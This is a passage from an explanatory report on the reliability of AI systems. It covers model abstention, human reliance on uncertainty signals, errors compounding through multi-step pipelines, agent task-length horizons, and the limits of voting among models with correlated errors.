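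Moon tested the four small models, each at three stages of training, on 500 factual questions. With a stated threshold of 75%, they abstained 20% of the time on average. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But raising the threshold from 50% to 90% made almost no difference with that line in place, and made the models abstain slightly less without it.

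This could easily mislead an integrator that sees a model abstain often and concludes that it is being careful. Moon also trained one model to abstain according to the stated threshold. With the threshold at 75%, it answered only 1% of questions, but when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words", it answered more than 93%. Moon's models were small, and the leading models in the *Nature* paper did respond to the threshold. An integrator should still test abstention with the exact prompt it will use.

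Current leading models also differ widely in how often they abstain. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight of them multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, with the option of abstaining. When the right answer was among the choices, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained, the Gemini models did so about 6% of the time, the Claude models 36% to 49%, and ChatGPT Astra 63%. The study then replaced the right answer with another wrong one, so the models should have abstained every time, but abstention rose by only 5 percentage points on average.

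Models have some internal information that could guide them. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) links models' decisions to abstain to their confidence, even after controlling for question difficulty. Part of the problem is scale. In another experiment that Moon cites, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when its instructions set the threshold at just 10%.

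Moon therefore had ordinary software decide whether to give the model's answer, by comparing the model's adjusted confidence with the threshold. At a threshold of 50%, the software let through answers to 46% of the questions, and 71% of those answers were right. When the models chose for themselves between an answer and "I abstain", they answered only 7% of the questions, and 82% of those answers were right. The software's advantage depended on having similar examples whose answers had been checked. When Moon fitted the adjustment on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, a threshold of 75% gave worse results than never answering.

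### Doubt that people can see

When a person decides what to accept, the signal has to change that person's behaviour. An effective signal would reduce overreliance without increasing underreliance.

In 2024, Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested how people respond when an AI expresses doubt. People answered medical questions using a fictional AI search engine that was sometimes wrong, and they could also consult other sources. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect. According to *The Decision to Verify*, people with the AI system still did worse overall than people without it.

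Better-calibrated probabilities from an AI system don't automatically lead to better human judgments. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), people learned to tell blast cells, immature blood cells that can be a sign of leukaemia, from other cells. One group saw an AI system's original probabilities, another saw recalibrated ones, and a third saw only the system's category for each cell. Only the group that saw the original, worse-calibrated probabilities became better calibrated, but compared with the others, it gained little in its ability to tell the cells apart.

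Highlighting doubtful words has produced conflicting results. In an experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, people used an AI search tool to choose between cars, and highlighting based on the model's confidence helped them notice wrong information. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment in which marking uncertain words made people agree with the AI more but didn't make them better at detecting errors. They probably rejected fewer right answers but accepted more wrong ones. Marking uncertain relations between facts made people less likely to click links or search the web, perhaps because they felt the checking had already been done. Highlights help only if they fall mainly on errors, which again depends on the model's discrimination. Readers may also assume that unmarked words have been confirmed.

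Disclaimers are the easiest signal to add but have the weakest evidence behind them. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews an experiment in which medical students made diagnoses with ChatGPT's advice. Students who saw the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes showed no detectable difference in how often they took the advice from those who saw no warning, with no sign that the warning reduced overreliance or increased underreliance. In another experiment in the review, by Bo and colleagues, people solved law-school entrance questions and estimation problems. A disclaimer and two other aids reduced overreliance but generally failed to make reliance more appropriate, which suggests that people also turned down good advice.

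### Explanations and sources

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) directly compared explanations with sources. They asked 162 people in the United States to check facts that an AI system had extracted from three articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. By design, 30% of the facts were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three passages that search software judged most relevant, and the third saw an explanation written by a language model. The table converts each group's average accuracy and acceptance rates into mistakes per 1,000 answers, of which 300 would be wrong.

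| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 79 | 58 | 178 |
| Right answers rejected | 64 | 111 | 14 |
| All mistakes | 143 | 169 | 192 |
| Average time per correct judgment | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |

People who read explanations accepted about 60% of the wrong answers, compared with 26% for those who had the full article, and were no less confident in their judgments. The passages made people stricter. They rejected 16% of the right answers, compared with 9% for those with the full article. Most of these rejections involved lists and summaries, where three passages may not have been enough to confirm everything. The groups' overall accuracy did not differ significantly, so their ranking by total mistakes is uncertain, but the extra wrong answers accepted with explanations are very unlikely to be due to chance.

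The experiment tested explanations under unfavorable conditions. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct. They actually prompted that model to justify the answer, although it sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong. A model instructed to look for errors might have done less damage. The participants also had no stake in the facts, unlike a lawyer or doctor.

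Explanations can reduce overreliance when they make an answer easy to check. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues showed this with mazes, where following a suggested route takes much less effort than finding one. Blanchard and colleagues similarly distinguish sources, which make checking easier, from explanations, which may only make an answer feel complete. In another experiment they review, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, whereas sources reduced reliance on wrong ones.

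Sources have no such effect on people who don't read them, and they can mislead when they seem to support a wrong answer, as they did for some of the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study. In *The Decision to Verify*, 199 people answered questions with a chatbot that was wrong half the time, and could search elsewhere. Some checked every answer and others checked none, and how much they checked depended more on their existing trust in chatbots than on the particular answer. People also agreed more with a chatbot's wrong answers when its style was warm and friendly, even though warmth carries no information about accuracy.

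### Making people answer first

Another approach is to make people think before they see the AI's answer. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this in 2021 with decisions about nutrition. Some participants had to make their own choice before the AI's suggestion appeared, while others had to wait for it or ask for it. These designs reduced overreliance compared with simply showing the suggestion and an explanation. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, which is a problem for any company that wants customers to keep using its product.

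I'm less sure how such steps affect underreliance. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study all answered before they saw the model's advice, and they still accepted some bad advice and rejected some good advice. Without a comparison group that saw the advice first, the study can't show whether answering first made either mistake more or less common. People who have committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it, so a step that protects them from bad advice could also make them resist good advice.

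### Which signals reduce both kinds of mistake

A signal that makes people more suspicious of every output will reduce overreliance but increase underreliance, and one that makes them more comfortable with every output will do the opposite. A signal can reduce both only if it distinguishes right outputs from wrong ones, a requirement that Model A failed to meet.

The best evidence that a signal can match trust to reliability comes from an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, who gave people short descriptions of the kinds of case in which an AI system tends to fail. Across three tasks, people caught more of the system's mistakes and relied on it more where it was accurate. Blanchard and colleagues, who include the experiment in their review, consider such targeted information more promising than general warnings, but caution that there is still little evidence. A description of an AI scribe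 might tell doctors that it sometimes records physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations, as two of the scribes in Fox and colleagues' study did. A doctor would then know which lines to read closely after a call, and would have no new reason to doubt the rest of the note.

Access to the full source is probably the next best choice. Compared with AI explanations, it more than halved the number of wrong answers that people accepted. But it also increased the rejection of right answers from 2% to 9%, and people took nearly twice as long. That tradeoff makes sense for drug doses but not for street addresses. First-person expressions of doubt also improved accuracy overall, but they don't help people decide which answers to trust if a model attaches them to every answer. General disclaimers and one-sided explanations don't meet the standard, and the evidence is too mixed or incomplete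 to say that highlighting or answering first does.

Before anyone can describe a system's failures, somebody has to measure where it fails on each kind of input in its actual work. A vendor can supply some of these measurements from its own tests, but only the integrator and its customers have the real cases. They would also need to measure again whenever the vendor updates the model, because a description accurate for the old version could direct a doctor's attention to the wrong part of the note.

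## How errors compound when models feed other systems

Errors compound when imperfect steps are chained together, which raises the system's overall error rate. For example, a doctor who knows where an AI scribe tends to fail can read those lines of a note closely, but the note often goes to another program next. Billing software turns the diagnosis into a code, and ordering software turns "repeat the blood test" into a request to the laboratory. If the note is wrong, both programs start from that error and may add their own.

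### The product rule

Suppose each of ten steps is right 99% of the time. Of 1,000 cases, 990 come through the first step correctly, about 980 through the second and about 904 through all ten. If step i succeeds with probability sᵢ, the chance that all n steps succeed is

S = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ

If each step succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, a 10-step process succeeds 90.4% of the time and a 100-step process 36.6%. For a 100-step process to succeed 99% of the time, each step can fail only about once in 10,000 runs.

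Morris, Valles and Hosseini Ghomi (2026), in *GraphFlow*, use this rule to explain why clinics need the workflow software their company makes. If ten steps are each 90% reliable, all ten succeed only 35% of the time. Morris et al. also warn that the rule's assumptions rarely hold exactly. The rule assumes that a failure at one step does not change the chance of failure at another, that errors are never corrected, and that any error ruins the result.

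### Errors that strike together

Without independence, the steps' error rates eᵢ give only a range for the chance that something goes wrong:

largest eᵢ ≤ P(at least one step fails) ≤ Σ eᵢ

The chance of at least one error in a chain is lowest when all the errors fall in the same cases and highest when no case has more than one. For ten steps with 1% error each, the range is 1% to 10%. Multiplying the steps' accuracies, which assumes that errors are independent, implies a failure rate of 9.6%. If errors tend to occur together, the chain fails less often than that. For example, a noisy recording might cause errors in the transcriber, the summariser and the billing software, but all three errors would affect the same consultation.

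In a 2025 pilot at three clinics, an early version of Morris and colleagues' software handled 8,728 patients and tried once per patient to create an order in the health-record system. It succeeded 97.08% of the time. Using the product rule, Morris and colleagues calculate that a workflow with ten such calls would succeed about 74% of the time. But success rates differed between the clinics, at 98.96%, 100% and 88.90%. Applying the rule within each clinic and then averaging over patients gives 79%. Such workflows would succeed about 90% of the time at the clinic with the most patients and 31% of the time at the clinic with the lowest success rate.

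Even 79% may be too low. Calls often failed because a clinician lacked permission to place orders in a particular department, which would probably block all ten calls for a patient or none of them. If every failure were like that, the chance of all ten calls succeeding would be the same as the chance of a single call succeeding.

Calculating the range requires each step's error rate inside the chain, which testing the step separately may not measure. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation*, study the software self-driving cars use to perceive the road. They distinguish primary errors, which a component makes regardless of its input, from propagated errors, which a bad input triggers. A blurred camera image makes the next component more likely to miss a car, but doesn't guarantee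 that it will. The output doesn't label errors as primary or propagated, so a log of failures at each stage can count one bad image several times.

### Errors that later steps repair

Now let a correct result go wrong at each step with probability e, and a wrong one be repaired with probability r. If w is the share of cases that are wrong before a step, the share afterwards is

w(1 − r) + (1 − w)e

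The first term is the wrong cases that stay wrong, and the second is the correct cases that go wrong. The two flows balance when w = e/(e + r), so error levels off there instead of rising towards 100%. Starting from a correct input, the share wrong after n steps is

wₙ = e/(e + r) × [1 − (1 − e − r)ⁿ]

With e at 2% and r at 10%, the results are:

| Steps | Wrong, with no repair | Wrong, with 10% repair |
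|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18.3% | 12.0% |
| 50 | 63.6% | 16.6% |
| 100 | 86.7% | 16.7% |

Repair makes a moderate difference over ten steps. Over 100 steps, a system without repair nearly always fails, while one with repair is right five times in six, even though each step catches only one in ten of the errors that reach it. For long tasks, an agent's ability to notice and undo its mistakes can therefore matter more than a small reduction in its error rate.

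Some errors also need no repair, because they don't affect the result. A medical transcript that drops an "um" counts as wrong by the usual measure, but the patient gets the same prescription. If only one error in five matters, a 1% error rate per step becomes an effective rate of 0.2%, and 100 steps succeed 81.9% of the time instead of 36.6%.

### A four-stage clinic pipeline

A hypothetical clinic passes each consultation through four programs, which transcribe the recording, summarise the transcript in a note, assign diagnosis and billing codes, and enter the orders. The table counts only errors that would change a code or an order. For now, it assumes that nobody corrects these errors and that each stage's error rate does not depend on what happened in the others.

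| Stage | Error rate on correct input | Newly wrong per 1,000 consultations | Wrong so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribe | 2% | 20 | 20 |
| Summarise | 5% | 49 | 69 |
| Code | 4% | 37 | 106 |
| Enter orders | 3% | 27 | 133 |

The pipeline gets 13.3% of consultations wrong, although all four vendors could truthfully claim at least 95% accuracy. If the errors clustered in the same difficult consultations, the pipeline's error rate could be as low as 5%, the same as its worst stage. It could not exceed 14%, the sum of the four stages' error rates.

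The effect of corrections depends on where they happen as well as how often. If the summariser corrected half of the transcription errors, as a reader might correct "orchestra violence", the total would fall only to 12.4%, because most errors arise later. If the ordering program corrected half of all the errors that reached it, the total would fall to 8.0%. However, a late stage can correct an error only if it still has something to compare it with, and the ordering program in this clinic has never received the recording.

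### Why a wrong output passes where a crash would not

If the summariser crashes, the coding program receives nothing and stops, and somebody gets an alert. But if the summariser adds a prescription the doctor never gave, the coding program receives the name of a real drug with a plausible dose in a valid unit. Software interfaces typically check that the required fields are present and have the right type, and a false statement can pass those checks as easily as a true one.

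*Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (Zhang, 2026) describes such failures as silent and gives an example from databases. An agent asks how many accounts were linked to a suspicious one, and the database returns a first page with 100 of the 343 rows. An agent that counts the rows will report 100. The query ran correctly and every row is accurate, but the answer is wrong. Zhang points out that forcing a model's output into a required format guarantees its syntax but not its meaning. The database could send the total along with the page, and an ordinary program could then reject the claim of 100, but no such check could establish that the agent had understood the question.

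A completion rate can therefore be a poor measure of accuracy. The 97.08% in the clinic pilot is the share of runs in which the record system accepted an order. The recorded failures were problems the software could detect, such as missing permissions and duplicated or deleted patient records. An order for the wrong test would have counted as a success if the system accepted it.

In *Less Is More*, Narasimhan (2026) measured completion and accuracy separately. The study compared three ways of using a language model to answer questions about program code, on 20 tasks that each model attempted three times. In the direct method, the model wrote a query in a specialised language. In the form method, it filled in a fixed form, and ordinary software wrote the query. In the agent method, it chose among five tools over up to ten steps. The table gives the share of attempts that produced the right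 result.

| Model | Direct | Form | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 72B | 43% | 58% | 25% |
| Llama 70B | 30% | 55% | left out after technical failures |
| Qwen 7B | 32% | 35% | 15% |
| Llama 8B | 30% | 35% | 15% |

The agent was the least accurate method with every model that could be compared, and it processed about eight times as much text as the form method. With Llama 8B, it gave an answer in every run, but 85% of those answers were wrong.

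Narasimhan suggests compounding as an explanation, noting that four tool calls at 90% accuracy would all succeed 66% of the time. These figures are illustrative because the study didn't measure the accuracy of individual calls. Other explanations are possible. The agent answered in free text, which may be harder to match with the expected output, and the models are much weaker than the leading agents of late 2026. The result is weaker evidence for compounding than for giving a model fewer chances to go wrong when ordinary software can do part of the job.

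### What happens to a planted error

Researchers can trace an error through a system by planting it themselves. Singh and Pawar (2026) did this in *The Hallucination Snowball*, using four AI agents that wrote reports on company accounts. The agents acted as researcher, analyst, writer and reviewer, and each received only the previous agent's text. After the researcher agent finished, Singh and Pawar changed 346 figures, mostly to plausible values.

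One illustration starts with Boeing's cost of sales changed from $63.1 billion to $71.2 billion. An analyst uses the false figure to calculate an 8.3% rise, and a writer attributes it to supply-chain problems. The reviewer has no source documents and approves the report because it is internally consistent.

When GPT-4o looked for suspicious claims without access to the sources, it flagged 72.0% of the altered figures in the researcher's output but only 50.9% in the final report. A program that had the correct figures found 91.9% in the researcher's output and 67.1% in the final report. Both methods missed the same 23.7% of errors at the final stage, though some of those may no longer have been in the text. In a separate run with a different model and no checks, only 60.7% of the altered figures remained in the final report.

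Singh and Pawar also compared the program's checks at different points. It caught 75.4% of the errors after the first stage but only 10.7% after the third. Checking at every handoff left 16.2% of the errors in the final report, compared with 58.4% when the program checked only at the end. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because nobody could correct the errors that the final check flagged. The falling detection rates are more convincing evidence that errors become harder to find as facts turn into calculations and then into prose.

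In the recovery model, r therefore shrinks along the chain. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, tested whether later stages could repair more errors if they had the original material. They divided the work of solving 120 maths problems into four stages: extracting the facts, setting up the calculation, carrying it out and formatting the answer. They planted a wrong intermediate result and a wrong answer in the first stage.

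When each stage saw only the previous stage's output, the planted error reduced Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 57% to about 21%. When the three later stages could also see the original problem, the model solved 60% of the problems despite the error. Across the four models tested, seeing the problem raised accuracy by 23 to 39 percentage points. To check whether longer prompts alone explained the gain, the researchers replaced the words of the problem with blanks, and most of the gain disappeared.

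For Qwen3-14B, showing the problem to just the next stage brought most of the benefit. In the invented clinic, that would mean giving the coding program the transcript as well as the note. This would not help with errors in the transcript itself. To catch those, a later stage would need the recording.

Even with no planted error, three of the four models did better by 13 to 32 percentage points when they answered the whole problem in one call instead of through the pipeline. The fourth showed no clear difference. A three-stage version of the pipeline roughly matched the single call. Bu and colleagues used fairly small models with step-by-step reasoning turned off, so a stronger model might lose less. Still, dividing a task among agents doesn't automatically make it more reliable, and an integrator should compare any pipeline with one direct call.

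An error in a source that agents share is much harder to repair than one in a single agent's input. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) planted factual errors in six arrangements of agents, including chains, debates and votes. Accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when all the agents received the same error with the question, but by only about 2 to 4 points when one agent received it. The shared error produced a common-cause failure, in which several components fail together because they share a source, a prompt or training data. Such failures overlap on the same cases, which keeps the number of failed cases down, but they also leave no agent with a clean copy from which to correct the others.

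Yu and colleagues also tried to predict how far an error would spread by measuring how each agent responded to bad input and combining the measurements. Their predicted ranking of the conditions had an average correlation of 0.84 with the observed ranking, compared with 0.47 for a method that ignored the intermediate steps. However, their estimates of the effect's size were only slightly better than that method's. An integrator could use such measurements to find the most vulnerable arrangement, but would still have to run the whole system to learn its error rate.

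### Task length and the half-life model

An AI agent decides what to do next as it goes, so its number of steps isn't fixed. Researchers therefore often measure a task by how long a human expert would need for it. The research organisation METR fits a curve to each agent's success rate on software tasks of different lengths (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate, and its 80% horizon is the length at which the curve predicts 80%.

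In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a version of the product rule for these data. If a task consists of many small steps, each with the same chance of ending the attempt, success falls exponentially with task length:

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where t is the task's length in human time and h is the 50% horizon. The horizon is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive substance. In survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last, such a process has a constant hazard: an agent that has got this far is as likely to fail in the next minute as it was in the first.

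If the hazard is constant, the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found 80% horizons that were only a sixth to a quarter of the 50% horizons. For GPT-5, METR's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong. A constant hazard would have given an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes.

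Agents failed more often on short tasks, relative to long ones, than the half-life model predicts. One explanation is that the hazard, or rate of failure, falls as an agent gets further into a task. Ord accepted this in 2026 and concluded that "AI agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate" (quoted in Zhao, 2026, *Within-task hazards of AI agents*).

Zhao shows that the curve can't establish whether the hazard changes during a task, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. If an agent has a half-life of one hour on half the tasks of each length and 16 hours on the rest, it will succeed on 73% of one-hour tasks and 58% of two-hour tasks. A single constant hazard would predict 53% for the two-hour tasks, so the hazard seems to fall with time, although it is constant within every task. The same curve could also occur if the hazard rose within each task.

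In METR's repeated runs of the same tasks, Zhao found no clear sign that the hazard falls as a task proceeds, and some evidence that it rises for several leading models. But this analysis assumes that the opening steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short one.

Zhao tested that assumption with a chain of simple sums, each using the previous answer, and found that it didn't hold. When the open model Qwen3-8B had to do 24 sums, it got all of them right in 87% of 800 runs. When it had to do 48, it got the first 24 right in only 72%, although they were the same sums. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, lost 32 percentage points when the task grew from 48 to 96 sums. Much of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. These were small models on an artificial task, but the experiment shows that a step's error rate can depend on the length of the whole job, so an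 integrator can't safely measure it on a short task and multiply to predict the result of a longer one.

When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the second half of the task separately, starting from the correct intermediate answer, its error rate fell back to about that of a short task. In practice, someone would have to verify the intermediate answer first.

### How long a task agents can do now

The 50% horizon has grown quickly. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, up from about five for the model released two and a half months earlier (Cotra, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's test has few tasks that long and the model could do most of the shorter ones. If the 80% horizon was still four to six times shorter, it would have been two to three hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* recommends using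 the 80% figure to decide how much work to hand to an agent without review, though many businesses would want a success rate well above 80%.

Stronger models have appeared since, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), likewise reports that the abilities needed for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

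The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that a systematic error in them as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time hardly changed in any version of the analysis. An hour of human time also doesn't always represent the same number of steps or the same difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks get little harder for AI between two and 30 minutes of human time, so going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

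### A million steps without an error

In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues at Cognizant AI Lab reported that a system built on language models had solved the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle, making all 1,048,575 moves correctly. By the product rule, even a 50% chance of doing this requires an error rate of about one in 1.5 million moves, far lower than the underlying model could achieve alone.

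The researchers gave each move to a fresh copy of the model, which saw only the strategy, the current position and the previous move. They discarded answers that showed signs of confusion and chose among the rest by voting. The prompt never grew longer, so the system avoided the problem that Zhao found with long tasks.

The result refutes the claim that language models inevitably fail over very long chains. But the puzzle is unusually well suited to this method because its rules divide the task into identical steps, each with one right answer, and the position of the disks contains everything needed for the next step. Summarizing a consultation lacks this structure, since two good summaries can differ and no single sentence of the transcript contains all the information needed to decide what belongs in the note.

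### When the compounding argument works

An agent's chance of completing a long task depends on how often it makes errors that matter and go uncorrected. Sceptics often multiply a modest accuracy per step over many steps and conclude that long tasks are out of reach. The multiplication is valid, but the accuracy they start from usually counts every mistake, including those the agent would correct. If a 12-hour task takes an agent 500 actions, a 50% success rate means that on average only about 0.14% of its actions introduce an error that matters and goes uncorrected. Agents probably make far more mistakes than that and recover from most of them. When METR's researchers read through failed attempts for their 2025 paper, they noticed that newer models adapted to their mistakes much better than an older one, which tended to repeat them. Recovery is easier in software tasks, because an agent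 can run the program and see that it doesn't work.

The argument is much stronger when later steps have no access to the source, nothing tests the intermediate results, and errors look like ordinary output. These conditions apply more to the invented clinic than to a coding agent.

It also holds when an error causes harm immediately. The recovery model gives the share of cases that are wrong at the end, which was 12% after ten steps, but 18% are still wrong at some point, with or without repair. Only the end matters for a draft report, but correcting a drug order at step nine is too late if a nurse gave the drug at step six.

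In a chain as short as the clinic's, adding the four error rates gives 14%, close to the 13.3% from the product rule. The sum remains an upper limit even if the errors aren't independent, so it is a convenient starting point for dividing an allowance for error among the stages. However, the limit is reliable only if each rate comes from tests on the inputs that the stage actually receives. A coding program that gets 4% of tidy, doctor-written notes wrong may do considerably worse on notes from the summariser.

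## Whether voting, checking and human review contain errors

Redundancy is the common response to compounding errors. If one summariser gets 5% of a clinic's notes wrong, the integrator can run three and keep what at least two of them agree on, or have another model or a person check the result. How much this helps depends on how often the summarisers and checkers fail on the same cases.

### The arithmetic of a vote

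Suppose three models each fail with probability p = 5%, and count the vote as failed whenever at least two of them do. If their errors are independent, the failure rate is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 0.7%

That is about a seventh of the error rate of one model. Now suppose half of each model's failures have a shared cause, such as an ambiguous line in a prompt that all three receive. For common-cause failures like this, Tunctürk and colleagues borrow a formula from safety engineering. If γ is the share of a model's failures with a shared cause, then

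c = γp

q = (p − c) / (1 − c)

F = c + (1 − c)[3q²(1 − q) + q³]

c is the chance that the shared cause makes all three models fail, q is each model's chance of failing by itself when the shared cause doesn't, and F is the failure rate of the vote. With γ at one half, c is 2.5%, q is about 2.6% and F is 2.7%. Adding models barely helps, because nearly all the remaining failures come from the shared cause. Five models would bring F down to 2.5%, and no number of models could bring it below that.

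Something also has to count the votes, and it can fail too. A program might treat "5 mg" and "5 milligrams" as different answers, for example. If the voter fails with probability v, the whole arrangement fails with probability

v + (1 − v)F

which can never be less than v.

| Failures with a shared cause | Perfect voter | Voter fails 1% of the time | Voter fails 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
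| None | 0.7% | 1.7% | 5.7% |
| Half | 2.7% | 3.7% | 7.6% |
| All | 5.0% | 6.0% | 9.8% |

A voter that fails 5% of the time makes the system worse than a single model, even if the models' errors are independent.

In the invented clinic, replacing the summariser with three that vote would cut the pipeline's overall error rate from 13.3% to 11.2%, assuming a perfect voter and that the summarisers share half their failures. The summarisers all read the same transcript, so voting can't correct transcription errors, and it doesn't reduce errors in the coding and ordering programs.

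### Three models and nine chemicals

The chemical-hazard experiment by Tunctürk and colleagues, with ten runs on each of nine substances, also tested a vote in which software kept every warning that at least two of the three models listed. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that a company can run on its own computers, failed in 30 runs and Gemini 2.5 Flash in seven. The vote failed in one of its 90 runs, but GPT-5-mini alone failed in none.

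That one failure came from the voting rule's fallback. A server error had removed Gemini's answer, so the rule required the two remaining models to agree, and Qwen left out a warning for acetone. The researchers advise integrators to test the combining rule like any other component, including what it does when a model is unavailable.

Voting protected against relying on the weakest model, which is useful to an integrator who doesn't know which model is best. Voting did not clearly beat the best model, and nine substances are too few to show whether it could. When the researchers counted each substance once, instead of treating repeated runs as new evidence, the plausible failure rate ranged from 0.4% to 34% for GPT-5-mini and from 5% to 41% for the vote.

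The experiment also can't show how often the models fail together. If Gemini and Qwen had failed independently from run to run, they should have failed together about three times, and they never did. But all of Gemini's failures were on one of the seven substances with several warnings, and all of Qwen's were on three others. If those substances had been picked at random for each model, there would still be a four in seven chance of no overlap.

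### A claim of 3.4 errors per million

Some claims for voting are much stronger. In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) report 3.4 errors per million actions from models that each fail 5% of the time. They work for Lyzr, a company that sells software for AI agents. The figure matches the Six Sigma quality target in manufacturing. Their system splits a job into small actions, runs each action five times across different models, and adds votes, up to 13, when the result is close.

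The paper assumes that separate runs fail independently because they use different random seeds. According to its appendix, the error rates "follow directly from the binomial probability formula", so the figure of 3.4 errors per million is calculated rather than observed. The formula gives about 1 error per million for 13 votes, which suggests that 3.4 is the target. Confirming the target by testing would take nearly 900,000 actions in a row without an error.

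Patel and colleagues also give a formula for correlated errors. If ρ is the correlation between the models' errors (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if the models always fail together), and P is the failure rate with independent errors, the system's failure rate is at most

(1 − ρ)P + ρp

The paper puts the correlation ρ at about 0.08 for models from different families. With p at 5%, that gives an error rate of 0.4%, or 4,000 errors per million, more than a thousand times the headline figure. Patel and colleagues nevertheless conclude, because of an algebra error, that the system could tolerate a correlation of about 0.99. Solving their formula correctly for 13 votes gives a maximum of about 0.00005.

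An error rate of 0.4% would still be a large improvement on 5%, so the arithmetic isn't an argument against voting itself. Patel and colleagues also acknowledge that voting can't correct a bias that all the models share, and how much bias they share is still an open question.

### How often models make the same mistake

Most measured correlations are well above 0.08. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one multiple-choice leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choices. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when the models came from different companies. If that continues, voting will add less accuracy as models improve.

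The same problem affects a model that grades another model's work. The grader will accept a wrong answer if it would have given that answer itself. In the leaderboard data, model graders overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the grader's own developer.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one contradicted the other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

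n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Because the models' errors were correlated, their nine votes were worth only about 2.2 independent votes. At that level of correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only 2.6. Using models from different families barely helped, since their errors were nearly as correlated as those of models from the same family. The majority was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items and the best single model on 71.8%, whereas Kohli estimates that independent voters would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

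In this test, the right answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. The test deliberately included some items on which people disagreed, so some of the errors are matters of opinion. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine votes were still worth only 2.7.

Results from law are similar. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. On average, 87% of the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option. A vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. The vote gave weak models the same weight as strong ones, so a smaller panel of strong models might have done better.

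Models can also make the same errors because the test is flawed. Some of the hardest Colombian questions referred to documents that the models had not received. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) likewise describes models that agreed on a supposedly wrong answer because the question was faulty.

Voting works better when there are many possible wrong answers. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains that if wrong answers differ from one another while right ones agree, the right answer can win with less than half the votes. In a long calculation, two mistakes rarely produce the same number. But when the researchers sampled the same model repeatedly, it often repeated the same wrong answer, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.97. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports that giving each copy a different strategy failed as a remedy on competition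 mathematics.

### Agents that see each other's work

In a vote, the models answer independently. Many systems instead let agents exchange work, so they can correct each other but also mislead each other. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared five structures across 260 configurations and six benchmarks, allowing each the same total amount of reasoning text. They measured error amplification, which is how much errors multiply in the agents' written reasoning relative to a single agent.

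| Structure | Tasks completed | Error amplification |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Separate agents, results merged | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| Agents that debate as equals | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| Agents under a coordinator | 46.3% | 4.4 |
| Coordinator plus direct exchange | 45.2% | 5.1 |

The separate agents failed on 63% of tasks and the single agent on 53%, a ratio of about 1.2, so the amplification figure of 17.2 doesn't mean that separate agents fail 17 times as often. Once the researchers accounted for other differences between the systems, the amplification figure did not significantly predict success.

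The kind of task mattered much more. A coordinator raised scores by 81% on financial analysis, where agents could research different parts of a question separately. Agents working separately lowered scores by 70% on a planning game in which each step depended on the last. Across all tasks and structures, using several agents lowered performance by an average of 0.3%. The fixed budget left each agent in a team with less room to reason, so teams might do better with a larger one.

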